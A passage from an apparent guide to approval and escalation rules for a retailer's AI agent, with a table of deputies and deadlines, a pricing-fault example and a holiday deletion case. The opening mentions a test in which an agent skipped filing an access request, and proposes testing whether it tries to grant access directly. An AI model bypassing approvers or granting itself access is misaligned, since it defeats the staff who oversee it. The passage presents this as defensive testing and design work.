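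In the real test, the agent could have filed an access request but didn't. Naming a backup approver might make agents less likely to skip this step, because a request would be more likely to get an answer before the deadline, but Vuppala didn't measure the effect. The system must still refuse unapproved actions if the agent ignores the backup approver.

Vuppala recommends testing this before release by giving the agent the same user and urgency and letting it try to grant access directly. Emily's permissions should not change. The retailer could repeat the test with both the customer records manager and the privacy officer marked as absent, so that the agent has nobody left to ask.

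### Defaults for the retailer

The time limits in the table are illustrative. Planned absences, conflicts of interest and vacant posts skip the first wait.

| Category | If the approver doesn't answer | If the deputy doesn't answer either | What the agent may do meanwhile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unusual or bulk reads | Privacy officer after 4 working hours | Deny | Continue with ordinary lookups |
| Messages in an employee's name | Wait, with no deputy | Not applicable | Keep the draft |
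| Messages that promise something | Finance officer after 2 working hours | Don't send | Tell the customer that her case is under review |
| Large refunds | Finance officer after 4 working hours | Deny after two working days and return the case to the support team | Tell the customer when to expect an answer |
| Record deletions | Privacy officer after one working day | Keep the record and the request | Lock the account |
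| Production changes | Another engineer after 15 minutes for a fault, or 4 working hours otherwise | Make no change, unless an engineer uses the override | Take a remedy that a rule already permits |
| Grants of access | Privacy officer after 4 working hours | Deny | Refer the question to a colleague who already has access |
| Changes to the agent | Each approver's deputy after one working day | Keep the old settings | Continue within its existing limits |

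Suppose a faulty update at 2 a.m. changes the price of a $900 coffee machine to $9. Each sale could cost the retailer up to $891. Closing the checkout until 8 a.m. would lose $1,200 in sales at an illustrative $200 an hour, so two orders at the wrong price could cost more than closing. Under a rule the website manager has approved, the agent closes the checkout and calls the engineer on duty if a price falls by more than 90 per cent without a record of her approval.

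The agent also proposes restoring the old price, which the website manager has already approved. An automatic alert started the agent, so the engineer can approve its proposal as an independent reviewer. If she instead tells the agent to write a different repair, she becomes the initiating user and needs a second engineer to approve it. She tries two colleagues for 15 minutes each. If neither answers, she can use the override to release the repair, and a colleague reviews it in the morning. If she doesn't answer her own phone either, the checkout stays closed until somebody arrives.

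A deletion request during a holiday is much less urgent. On 26 December, a customer asks the retailer to erase her account, but the customer records manager and the privacy officer are both away until 2 January. The agent locks the account, stops marketing emails and tells her when somebody will decide. Staff can reverse these steps if she changes her mind or finance still needs the record.

Under the GDPR, a company normally has a month to act on a deletion request, so a week's wait is acceptable if the request stays open and the records manager finds it on her return. If the deadline fell during the holiday, the retailer would have to appoint another qualified deputy before the office closed. The clerk on duty shouldn't approve the deletion just because she is the only person there.
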